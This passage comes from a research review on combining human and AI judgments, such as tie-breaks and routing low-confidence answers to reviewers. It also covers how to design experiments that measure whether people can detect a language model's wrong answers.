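The prior odds come from the share of the model's answers that are correct. Both estimates already reflect these odds, so the formula divides by them once to avoid counting them twice. Suppose 80 percent of answers are correct, which makes the prior odds 4. For one answer, the model's confidence is 90 percent (odds of 9) and the user's is 60 percent (odds of 1.5). The combined odds are 9 × 1.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.4, or a probability of 77 percent. Although the user thought the answer was probably right, 60 percent counts as evidence against it because it is below the 80 percent of answers that are correct overall.

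The formula requires calibrated estimates and independent errors. If the user had been one of those who say 95 percent about nearly everything, the same calculation would have given 98 percent. The Bayesian model in the picture experiment deals with miscalibration and correlated errors by learning from examples with known answers. It estimates how each kind of confidence relates to accuracy and how strongly the two judges' scores are correlated.

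Confidence scores improved accuracy in that experiment. On the noisiest pictures, person–program pairs were right 67.4 percent of the time when the model used only their choices. Adding people's confidence, which they rated as low, medium or high, raised this to 70.1 percent. Adding the program's confidence scores instead raised it to 73.8 percent, and adding both raised it to 74.8 percent.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler method on a task for language models. Experts and three sizes of Llama 2 picked which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract gave the study's real results. The method multiplies each team member's choice by their confidence, then fits a weight for each member. The experts were slightly less accurate than the models, yet adding a human improved every team of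 models. A model also gained more from a human partner than from a second model.

Without the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably helped. Different items were hard for the experts and the models, so the experts' judgments could improve the combined result, but the method needed a way to determine when to rely on them. Yáñez and colleagues chose models and test items so that the experts and models performed similarly, because when one is much better, the other can add little. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so experts might add less to a current model.

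### A second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues, whose *Beyond AI advice* applies d′ to people who receive AI advice, tested a procedure that needs no confidence scores. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's verdict. In the usual alternative, the AI advises one person, who then decides.

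The researchers compared the two using ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting rearrests. To simulate the tie-break, the researchers formed every possible pair of judgments that people had made without AI. Nobody in the data worked as a tie-breaker, so the results can't show whether people would judge differently if they knew they were settling a dispute.

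The tie-break was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall difference was 4.45 points, with a 95 percent interval from 3.73 to 5.27. Its advantage comes from what happens when the first person and the AI disagree:

| | Final verdict right when the AI was right | Final verdict right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person who received advice | 34% | 80% |
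| Tie-breaker | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. This protected them from its errors but also made them reject most of its good advice. Tie-breakers, who had no answer of their own to defend, sided with a correct AI twice as often as people who received advice, but rejected fewer than half of its wrong verdicts. The AI disagreed and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13, so siding with it more often improved accuracy.

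Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of each procedure. H is the accuracy of a person alone, and M is the accuracy of the AI. A is the share of correct opposing advice that people adopt, and R is the share of incorrect opposing advice that they resist.

advice = H × M + H × (1 − M) × R + (1 − H) × M × A

tie-break = H × M + H × (1 − M) × H + (1 − H) × M × H

The three terms in each formula cover, in order, cases where both the person and the AI are right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. With H = 0.70, M = 0.77, R = 0.80 and A = 0.34, advice gives 0.539 + 0.129 + 0.079, or about 0.75. The tie-break gives 0.539 + 0.113 + 0.162, or about 0.81.

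The second result is too high because the formula assumes independent errors. It assumes the tie-breaker is right in 70 percent of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, but the observed rates were 71 percent when the AI was right and 47 percent when it was wrong. With those rates, the tie-break's accuracy falls to 0.78, and its lead over advice shrinks from nearly 7 points to about 3. The cases that mislead the AI evidently tend to mislead people too. The reported percentages imply that the first person and the AI were both wrong in about 10 of every 100 cases, compared with 7 if their errors were independent. When both are wrong on a two-way question, they agree, so the procedure accepts the wrong verdict without consulting the tie-breaker.

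The tie-breakers were also hardly better than people with advice at telling when the AI was right. They sided with it in 71 percent of disagreements when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.48. People with advice switched to the AI's answer in 34 percent of cases when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, a d′ of 0.43. The two groups differed much more in their criterion, since tie-breakers leaned toward the AI's answer (−0.31) and people with advice leaned toward keeping their own (0.63). These figures are rough because they come from averages over ten tasks, but they suggest that the tie-break works mainly by giving the AI's verdict more weight. Berger and colleagues note that on the hotel reviews, people could have done as well as the tie-break by taking more advice.

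*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* argues that combining human and AI judgments is most worthwhile if the result beats the AI alone, since people could otherwise just follow the AI. The tie-break does much less well by that standard, because with the observed rates its 0.78 is barely above the AI's own 0.77. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with six datasets, the tie-break beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and used 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets. The researchers' case for it therefore depends partly on laws and professional rules that require a person to approve the decision.

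Bringing in a second person to settle disagreements also takes more human work. The expected number of people per case is 1 plus the chance of a disagreement, or 1.39 with the accuracies used above and independent errors. In the ten datasets, 20 to 49 percent of cases needed a tie-breaker, so part of the advantage over AI advice comes from this extra work. An organisation would do best to save its experts for the tie-breaker role. With a high performer as tie-breaker, cases that began with a low performer were 17 points more accurate than if the low performer had received AI advice.

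A tie-break helps little when the tie-breaker can't do the task. Berger and colleagues also compared the tie-break with advice with an explanation, in 16 conditions. The tie-break was more accurate in 11 and less accurate in three, all involving the hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. With those accuracies, the formula gives the tie-break an accuracy of only 70 percent.

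This is a serious limit for language model answers. Lay people who would get about a third of MMLU questions right would disagree with most of a good model's answers, and a second lay person could seldom settle the disagreement. Most of the datasets are two-way classifications, so one side must be right in any disagreement. On an open question, the person, the model and the tie-breaker can give three different answers. Only one of the ten datasets used a chatbot's written verdicts. In that dataset, ChatGPT 3.5 judged 40 news headlines with an accuracy of 52 percent when the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. The tie-break's advantage there was 3 points, with an interval from −4 to 10.

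### Sending low-confidence answers to people

Having people review only the sentences on which the program has low confidence takes less human work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this by having people and a program judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. The program split each sentence into claims, searched the web and reached a verdict, repeating the process 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched the most common one. The reviewers, recruited through Prolific, could search online but at first saw nothing from the program.

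| Who judged | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| Program | 87.7% |
| Program, with people's majority vote on the 280 sentences of lowest confidence | 89.3% |

People were less accurate than the program overall but more accurate on sentences where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the program was right 60.5 percent of the time and people's majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. The researchers chose that threshold using the same data, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, but combining the two at a range of other thresholds was also more accurate than using the program alone.

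The percentages imply that the program made about 236 errors, 111 of them among the 280 sentences it sent to human reviewers. The reviewers never saw the other 125. Reviewing the 280 sentences produced a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts and took roughly 1,540 ratings, at five or six per sentence. One rating per sentence would have gained about 25, judging by the accuracy of individual reviewers in a later round.

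Jain and colleagues then gave reviewers different parts of the program's output for the difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. When reviewers also saw the program's reasoning and verdicts, their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. They were right more often when the program was right, but did worse than unaided reviewers when it was wrong.

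The accuracy of the whole procedure rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent when it used a majority vote of reviewers who saw the quotations. The quotations may not account for all of the rise, because this round came later and people from earlier rounds could take part again. Practice made a large difference. By the last round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7 percent of all the sentences, up from 75.1, and the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the program's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made reviewers less accurate than having no help.

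Some designs for routing assume much better reviewers. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, pass a question from a small language model to a larger one, and then to a human expert if the system is still too uncertain. They set the thresholds to minimise:

risk = chance of giving a wrong answer + a × computing cost + b × chance of asking the expert

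The weights a and b express how much the developer minds each cost. The method assumes that the expert always gives the correct answer when asked. If so, and ignoring computing costs, asking is worthwhile whenever the model's chance of error is greater than b. If the reviewer is right 71 percent of the time, that chance has to exceed b + 0.29. With perfect reviewers, the Gemini procedure would have reached 93.5 percent instead of 89.3 percent.

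*Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) describes a related method called "trust or escalate", in which a second model decides whether to trust an answer or pass it to a person. The method's mathematical guarantee is about agreement with human experts, so it doesn't cover mistakes the experts would make too.

Routing also depends on a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested small models that score students' work and send doubtful cases to a larger model rather than to a person. Gemini Lite's confidence hardly varied, so it couldn't be used to identify the cases that needed help, and routing never closed the accuracy gap with the larger model. A small GPT model's confidence did separate the cases but was too low throughout, so half of its decisions went to the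 larger model and most of the savings from using a small model were lost.

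## Designing an experiment on the detection of wrong answers

How well people seem to judge a model's answers depends partly on the experiment's design. The same readers can score well on one set of answers and worse than chance on another.

### Which answers participants see

Researchers can use a model's natural errors or plant errors themselves. Planting lets them show some participants a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question, so participants can't spot wrong answers just by noticing which questions are hard. But the researchers then also determine, perhaps unintentionally, how easy the errors are to find. Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors from their main experiment because hardly anyone in the pilot found them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 51 percent of the planted false positives and 40 percent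 of the false negatives.

Planted errors also make it hard to compare users' judgments with the model's confidence. The model would probably assign a low probability to an answer it didn't give, so its confidence would distinguish right answers from planted errors better than from the model's own mistakes.

Kim and colleagues used an intermediate method in their 2025 experiment. They told ChatGPT that a wrong answer was correct and asked it to explain why. They considered the replies similar to those it gave when simply asked the question. However, some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none for right answers did, perhaps because ChatGPT had to justify answers it wouldn't have given.

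Natural errors avoid these problems but tend to be more common on harder questions, so participants may guess from the question alone that an answer is wrong. To prevent this, researchers could ask the model each question many times and keep only the questions it sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly. The model would then have produced both the correct and incorrect answers to each question. This method leaves out errors that the model makes every time, so it should supplement an ordinary sample of errors, not replace it.

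The choice of questions can push discrimination below chance. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they tried 32 yes-or-no questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Guessing would get half of them right, so most of these were probably questions on which people hold a false belief. When participants saw the AI's answer without an explanation or sources, they agreed with 78 percent of the wrong answers and 67 percent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of −0.33. People who compare answers with their own beliefs would produce this result. If only 40 percent of people would answer a question correctly, a wrong answer matches what the other 60 percent already think. Questions that people get right half the time would have been just as hard to answer from memory, without favouring the wrong answers.

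Steyvers and colleagues selected questions by model confidence, which changed the mix of easy and hard ones. A simpler method is to draw one random sample from the model's right answers and another from its wrong ones. The AUC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it doesn't depend on the number of each. The samples should therefore give about the same AUC as the full set.

### How many of the answers are wrong

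The error base rate is the share of the answers shown that are wrong. Changing it can greatly change some results even if participants judge each answer in the same way. Suppose they accept 75 percent of right answers and 55 percent of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.55. People who read the full reasoning trace in the experiment with Indian entrance exam problems had rates close to these. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 answers.

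| Wrong answers shown | Answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 650 | 42% | 350 | 64% |
| 200 (20%) | 710 | 15% | 290 | 31% |
| 50 (5%) | 740 | 3.7% | 260 | 8.7% |

When half the answers are wrong, 42 percent of the answers that participants accept are wrong. When only 5 percent are wrong, 3.7 percent of the answers they accept are wrong, which is not much better than the 5 percent they would get by accepting everything, and more than nine in ten of the answers they reject are correct.

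The "false trust" rates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* are also shares of accepted answers, so they apply only when half the answers are wrong. The researchers chose this proportion because people who trust a nearly perfect model are right most of the time, which would make every type of explanation look good. This is sensible if researchers also report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, so that readers can calculate the results for other base rates.

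Such a calculation assumes that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates if errors were rarer. Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an image of a suitcase, suggest that they might not. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes Wolfe and colleagues' original finding that people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that other researchers have found this "low-prevalence effect" in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

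*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that none was present. Their criterion moved by about 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity didn't change reliably. Shifts were larger in the smaller studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

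Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of images. They argue that lapses of attention cause most of the misses. If so, language model users' attention could also lapse during a long session of mostly correct answers, causing them to miss errors.

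If readers shifted their threshold by half a standard deviation toward accepting, the acceptance rates in the example would rise to 88 percent for right answers and 73 percent for wrong ones. Readers would then catch 27 percent of the errors instead of 45 percent. With 5 percent of answers wrong, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise only from 3.7 to 4.2 percent, so the shift would be hard to detect with this measure.

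No one appears to have tested the low-prevalence effect with language model answers. Anthis and colleagues came closest by varying how often an AI drawing tool failed, but they measured people's bids for the tool, not whether people noticed errors.

The effect may not apply to users of language models, who rarely find out whether they judged an answer correctly. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people received feedback after every image. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people include more borderline cases in a category when it becomes rare. Users of a very accurate model might similarly start to count small flaws as errors.

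Feedback in practice rounds can also affect the results. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people looked for blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Blast cells appeared in 20 percent of the images used to measure performance. When the researchers increased the share of images with blast cells from 20 to 50 percent among those with feedback, people missed fewer blast cells but raised more false alarms. A practice round in which half the answers are wrong could similarly make people more suspicious in the main test.

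### What participants do with each answer

Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the model's lets researchers measure how much they rely on agreement between the two, but it can change how they judge the model's answer. Having a separate group answer the same questions without AI would show how many people know each answer without affecting those judgments.

After reading the model's answer, participants can give a verdict, estimate the probability that the answer is correct or mark its errors. Verdicts are easy to give and provide the two acceptance rates. Probability ratings also provide an AUC and a calibration error. Researchers sometimes turn ratings into verdicts by counting any rating above 50 percent as acceptance, but someone might rate an answer at 60 percent and still refuse to use it.

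Some experiments offer a "not sure" option, and researchers should decide in advance how to count it. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether their teammates in an online chat were humans or AI systems, and chose "not sure" in 16 percent of judgments. Counting these as "not AI" or leaving them out gives the same d′, 0.12, but the choice could matter more if people answered "not sure" mostly for wrong answers.

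People can suspect an error without acting on it, or reject an answer without knowing what is wrong with it. The experts in *EduPanel* rated their agreement lower for planted errors than for correct outputs (AUC 0.77). They objected to 44 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. But they changed their own ratings of the videos about as often after correct outputs (17 percent) as after planted errors (21 percent). Researchers who recorded only those changes would have missed most of the experts' ability to detect errors. The changes don't measure acceptance either, because an expert can be right to keep their own rating after seeing a wrong output.

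In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who hadn't answered clarifying questions asked for changes to 61 percent of the faulty recommendations but described the error in only 38 percent, probably partly because some of the changes they requested were matters of taste.

An experiment should record whether participants suspect an error, whether they would use the answer, and whether they can say what is wrong. The question about what is wrong should come last because it prompts participants to look for faults. Participants should also be able to object to correct answers, so that researchers can count false objections.

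### Sources, incentives and warnings

Access to outside sources changes what an experiment measures. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, adding links to answers without explanations raised d′ from −0.33 to 0.15, even though participants opened a link for only 28 percent of those answers. Researchers who want to measure judgment of the text alone must forbid searching, but a ban is hard to enforce online. Steyvers and colleagues had participants sign a pledge to do their best and told those who judged trivia answers not to look anything up.

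People may also search because they suspect an answer is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people who saw a bar showing the answer's uncertainty reported searching the internet for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones. The rates did not reliably differ for people who saw no uncertainty information. Asking participants to rate each answer before and after any search would separate the effect of the answer's text from that of the search.

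Paying participants for each correct verdict can reward them for accepting every answer when few answers are wrong. In the exam experiment, participants earned 25 cents per correct verdict, which worked because half the answers were wrong. If only 5 percent were wrong, a participant who accepted everything would earn 95 percent of the maximum, while one who tried to spot errors, with the acceptance rates in the example, would earn about 74 percent.

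With probability ratings, researchers can use a quadratic rule:

bonus = maximum × [1 − (stated probability − outcome)²]

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Participants maximize their expected bonus by stating the probability they actually believe. But if errors are rare, careful reading adds little to the bonus. When 5 percent of answers are wrong, someone who always writes "95 percent" earns about 95 percent of the maximum, compared with 75 percent for someone who always writes "50 percent" when half are wrong.

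Larger rewards for catching errors might counteract a low-prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced this effect in visual search. However, larger rewards would probably also lead people to reject more correct answers.

Asking participants whether an answer is correct warns them that it may be wrong, and ordinary users seldom get such a warning. Zheng and colleagues did not mention errors in their instructions. They promised a small bonus for careful answers and paid it to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks, whether or not they had found the errors. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers could ask one group to judge each answer and another just to use the answers in a task, then compare how often each group accepts them.

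### Participants' knowledge and the answer key

Researchers should test what participants know, since people's ratings of their own knowledge can be badly wrong. A sample of specialists and lay people is useful only if both groups judge the same answers. Otherwise, specialists may detect more errors only because the errors they see are more obvious.

The answer key needs checking too. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* describes an experiment with 15 true and 15 false headlines. The researchers later realised that one "false" headline, about bats as the source of the virus, was better described as misleading or unverified. Removing it didn't change their results. Automatic marking agreed with human marking on 97 percent of Steyvers and colleagues' 336 trivia answers, so using it alone would have changed about ten marks.

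Marking errors lower the measured d′ most when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 3 percent of all marks are wrong. If half of the answers are wrong, the d′ of 0.55 in the earlier example falls only to 0.51. If only 5 percent of the answers are wrong, over a third of those marked "wrong" are actually right, and d′ falls to 0.36. Participants would seem worse at detecting errors than they are because they had accepted right answers that were marked "wrong".

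For facts that change, such as a company's chief executive, the question should state a date, and the researchers should check the answer again just before the experiment. Two people with relevant knowledge should mark each answer independently. If they still disagree after discussion, the researchers should drop the question.

### Analysing the judgments

Experiments on AI errors often measure different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments whose measures include the accuracy of people's final decisions, their acceptance of wrong answers, and their sensitivity and bias in signal detection terms. Research on false news also separates discernment from general scepticism, as *Spotting false news and doubting true news* does. For verdicts on model answers, d′ (sensitivity) and c (bias) make the same separation. AUC is the better choice for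 ratings.

When participants judge only a few answers each, many have acceptance rates of 0 or 1, which give an infinite d′. Caruso and colleagues used a standard correction that replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of answers of that kind, right or wrong, that the participant judged. If each participant judged four right and four wrong answers, with the acceptance rates in the example, about 41 percent would need a correction. A participant who judged every answer correctly would get a d′ of 2.30 with this correction and 2.56 with the earlier one, which adds 0.5 to each count. With 20 answers of each kind, that participant would get 3.92 and 3.96.

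Individual results are also hard to interpret when each person makes only a few judgments. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, 786 people made two judgments each, which is far too few to tell a good detector from a lucky guesser. The researchers still calculated a d′ for each person, found an average near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.70, and concluded that there was no minority of good detectors.

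A statistical model of all the judgments together avoids the need for these corrections:

z(chance of accepting) = −c + d′ × (½ if the answer is right, −½ if it is wrong) + participant effect + question effect

The participant effect accounts for some people accepting answers more readily than others, and the question effect accounts for some answers being more convincing. Friedman and colleagues included only a question effect, so their analysis treated 15 judgments by one person as if 15 different people had made them. Kim and colleagues included both effects but assumed that discrimination (d′) was the same for every person and question. Letting d′ vary across people and questions as well gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

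More participants can't make up for too few questions. Even with thousands of participants, an experiment with 12 questions might produce a result that is true only of those 12.

### How many judgments are enough

The number of judgments determines how small a difference in d′ an experiment can detect. If the judgments are independent:

variance of d′ = H(1 − H) ÷ (R × h²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (W × f²)

H is the share of right answers that users accept, and F is the share of wrong answers they accept. R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers judged, and h and f are the heights of the standard normal curve at z(H) and z(F). If H is 0.75 and F is 0.55, then h is 0.318, f is 0.396, and the variance is 1.86 ÷ R + 1.58 ÷ W.

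An experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, if the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. To detect a d′ difference of 0.3 with that probability, each group needs to judge about 600 right and 600 wrong answers, which makes 2,400 judgments in total. If only 5 percent of the answers are wrong, the total rises to about 11,700.

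Each group in the exam experiment made about 200 judgments, enough to reliably detect a difference in d′ only if it was about 0.7 or larger. Yan and colleagues' 1,572 judgments gave a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.26 for a single d′.

If each participant judges 40 answers, 60 people can provide 2,400 judgments. But some people detect errors better than others, and if their true d′ values have a standard deviation of 0.3, each of the two groups needs about 46 people, or 92 altogether. Showing both conditions to the same people brings the number back to about 60, as long as the conditions affect everyone similarly. Kim and colleagues used simulations based on pilot data to set a minimum of 300 participants. A simulation can also allow for differences between questions, which the formula ignores.

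### An experiment with a current model

The hypothesis is that a current model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than lay readers of its replies do. To test this, researchers could give one model difficult short-answer questions in biology and law, using the settings ordinary users have. If the model gets 80 percent right, 2,000 questions should produce about 400 errors, which leaves room to discard some. Two specialists in each subject would mark every answer without seeing the model's confidence, and the researchers would discard disputed questions. They would then randomly choose 150 right and 150 wrong answers in each subject from the rest.

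| Group | People | Task | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 160 | Judge 40 answers | 50% |
| Rare errors | 80 | Judge 40 answers | 10% |
| Without AI | 150 | Answer 40 questions | None shown |

Half of the people in each group have a degree in biology, and the other half have one in law. Everyone gets 20 questions from each subject, so each person is a specialist on half of the questions and a lay reader on the rest. The answers from people without AI show how hard each question is for specialists and for lay readers.

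Each participant sees the bare answer for half of the questions in each subject and the model's full reply for the other half, in random order. Comparing the two shows whether the reply's text helps participants judge the answer. Participants are told that some answers are wrong but not how many, and they get no feedback until the end. They estimate the probability that each answer is correct, say whether they would use it, and mark anything they think is wrong. The quadratic rule determines their bonus. After the last question, they search the web for information about four randomly chosen answers and rate those again.

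To measure the model's confidence, the researchers ask it every question another 20 times in new conversations. The confidence score is the share of these replies that agree in meaning with the answer participants saw. This measure works even if the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. As a second measure, the researchers present the answer as someone else's and ask the model for the probability that it is correct. They must choose the main measure before collecting data, or they could pick whichever makes the gap larger.

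The main comparison uses the full replies that people in the main group judged as lay readers. For each person, the researchers calculate one AUC from the person's ratings and another from the model's confidence in the same answers, counting ties as half. The discrimination gap is the average difference between the two AUCs. With 600 answers, a model AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, and the 95 percent interval for the gap should extend about 0.05 either side of the estimate. The researchers should check these figures with a simulation before the experiment begins.

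The group that sees few errors tests the low-prevalence effect. If the effect carries over from visual search, its members should accept a larger share of both right and wrong answers than the main group, with about the same d′. This group will judge only 320 wrong answers, but together with the main group's judgments, these should be enough to detect a difference in d′ of about 0.3.

The smallest discrimination gap in Steyvers and colleagues' Experiment 1 was 0.144, and about half of that, 0.07, is a reasonable minimum for a gap that matters. An interval entirely above 0.07 would support the hypothesis, one that includes 0.07 would be inconclusive, and one entirely below 0.07 would refute the hypothesis for this model and these kinds of questions. The researchers should report both AUCs, since a small gap could mean either that readers judge well or that the model's confidence predicts correctness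 poorly.
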